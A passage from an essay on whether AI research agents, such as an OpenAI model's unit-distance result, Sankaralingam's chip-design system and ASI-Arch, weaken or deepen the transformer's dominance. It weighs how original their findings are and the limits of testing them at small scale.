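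This has also worked outside matrix multiplication. The mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. For decades, most people believed that no arrangement could do much better than a rescaled square grid. In 2026 a model from OpenAI found arrangements that do. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that the result took only a straightforward query to a chatbot, and that experts called the method "clever" and "elegant".

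Something similar may be possible in hardware. Sankaralingam (2026), in *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment*, estimates that a well-funded chip company seriously considers 50 to 100 structurally different designs per generation, whereas his system at Nvidia can generate and rank more than 250 ideas a day. He gives an example of what people miss. A language model reads a prompt and writes an answer in two phases that place different demands on a chip. Chips specialised for each phase could handle 1.8 to 2.5 times as much work, yet the major companies kept shipping one design for both. However, generating ideas is easier than building chips, and the system's rankings are only as reliable as the simulations behind them.

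### The case that they deepen it

Agents learn from what people have already written, so they may explore the same ideas. Sankaralingam's system ran 165 times on problems from published papers with the solutions removed. It reproduced the published solution exactly in 32% of runs and found a valid alternative in 64%. The exact matches may come from good reasoning or from the model having seen the answers in training. Liu and colleagues traced about half the ideas in ASI-Arch's best designs to human papers and most of the rest to the system's own earlier experiments, and classed only about 7% as original.

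Some of this appears in the mathematics too. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen writes that a proof in his field, quantum computing, starts where his own paper left off and goes further with techniques that specialists in other areas probably already knew. Xie likewise found many established methods applied in new settings, but no new theory on the scale of those that have reshaped whole fields.

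A model trained on a field's papers can still reach results that researchers in the field didn't expect. OpenAI's model presumably learned from many papers that treated 2 as the likely exponent, but it proved otherwise. Applying a known technique in a distant field can also be a big step, especially if few people know both fields.

Small-scale testing is a more serious problem, since some designs may beat the transformer only at large sizes. ASI-Arch's largest test models had 340 million weights, while Kimi K3 has more than 8,000 times as many. Agents can run far more small tests than people can, but running more of them would not reveal an advantage that appears only at large sizes.

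Automated searches for new chip designs could tie hardware more closely to the transformer. Sankaralingam wants his system to learn from data on how customers use existing chips. He sees the many months needed to train a leading model as an advantage, because they keep a chip's workload stable enough to design for. Chips built this way would suit today's models even better, so a new architecture would start further behind. AlphaEvolve's faster code for Gemini has a similar effect, since each improvement to the existing architecture raises the standard that a new one must meet. The same agents could also write fast code for a new architecture, but someone has to decide that it is worth the computing time.

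The evidence for weaker lock-in is strongest in mathematics, where a proof is valid no matter how much work it took to find, and a computer can often check it. Nobody has an equivalent check for an AI architecture. Agents have made it much easier to propose a replacement for the transformer, but not to test one at full size.
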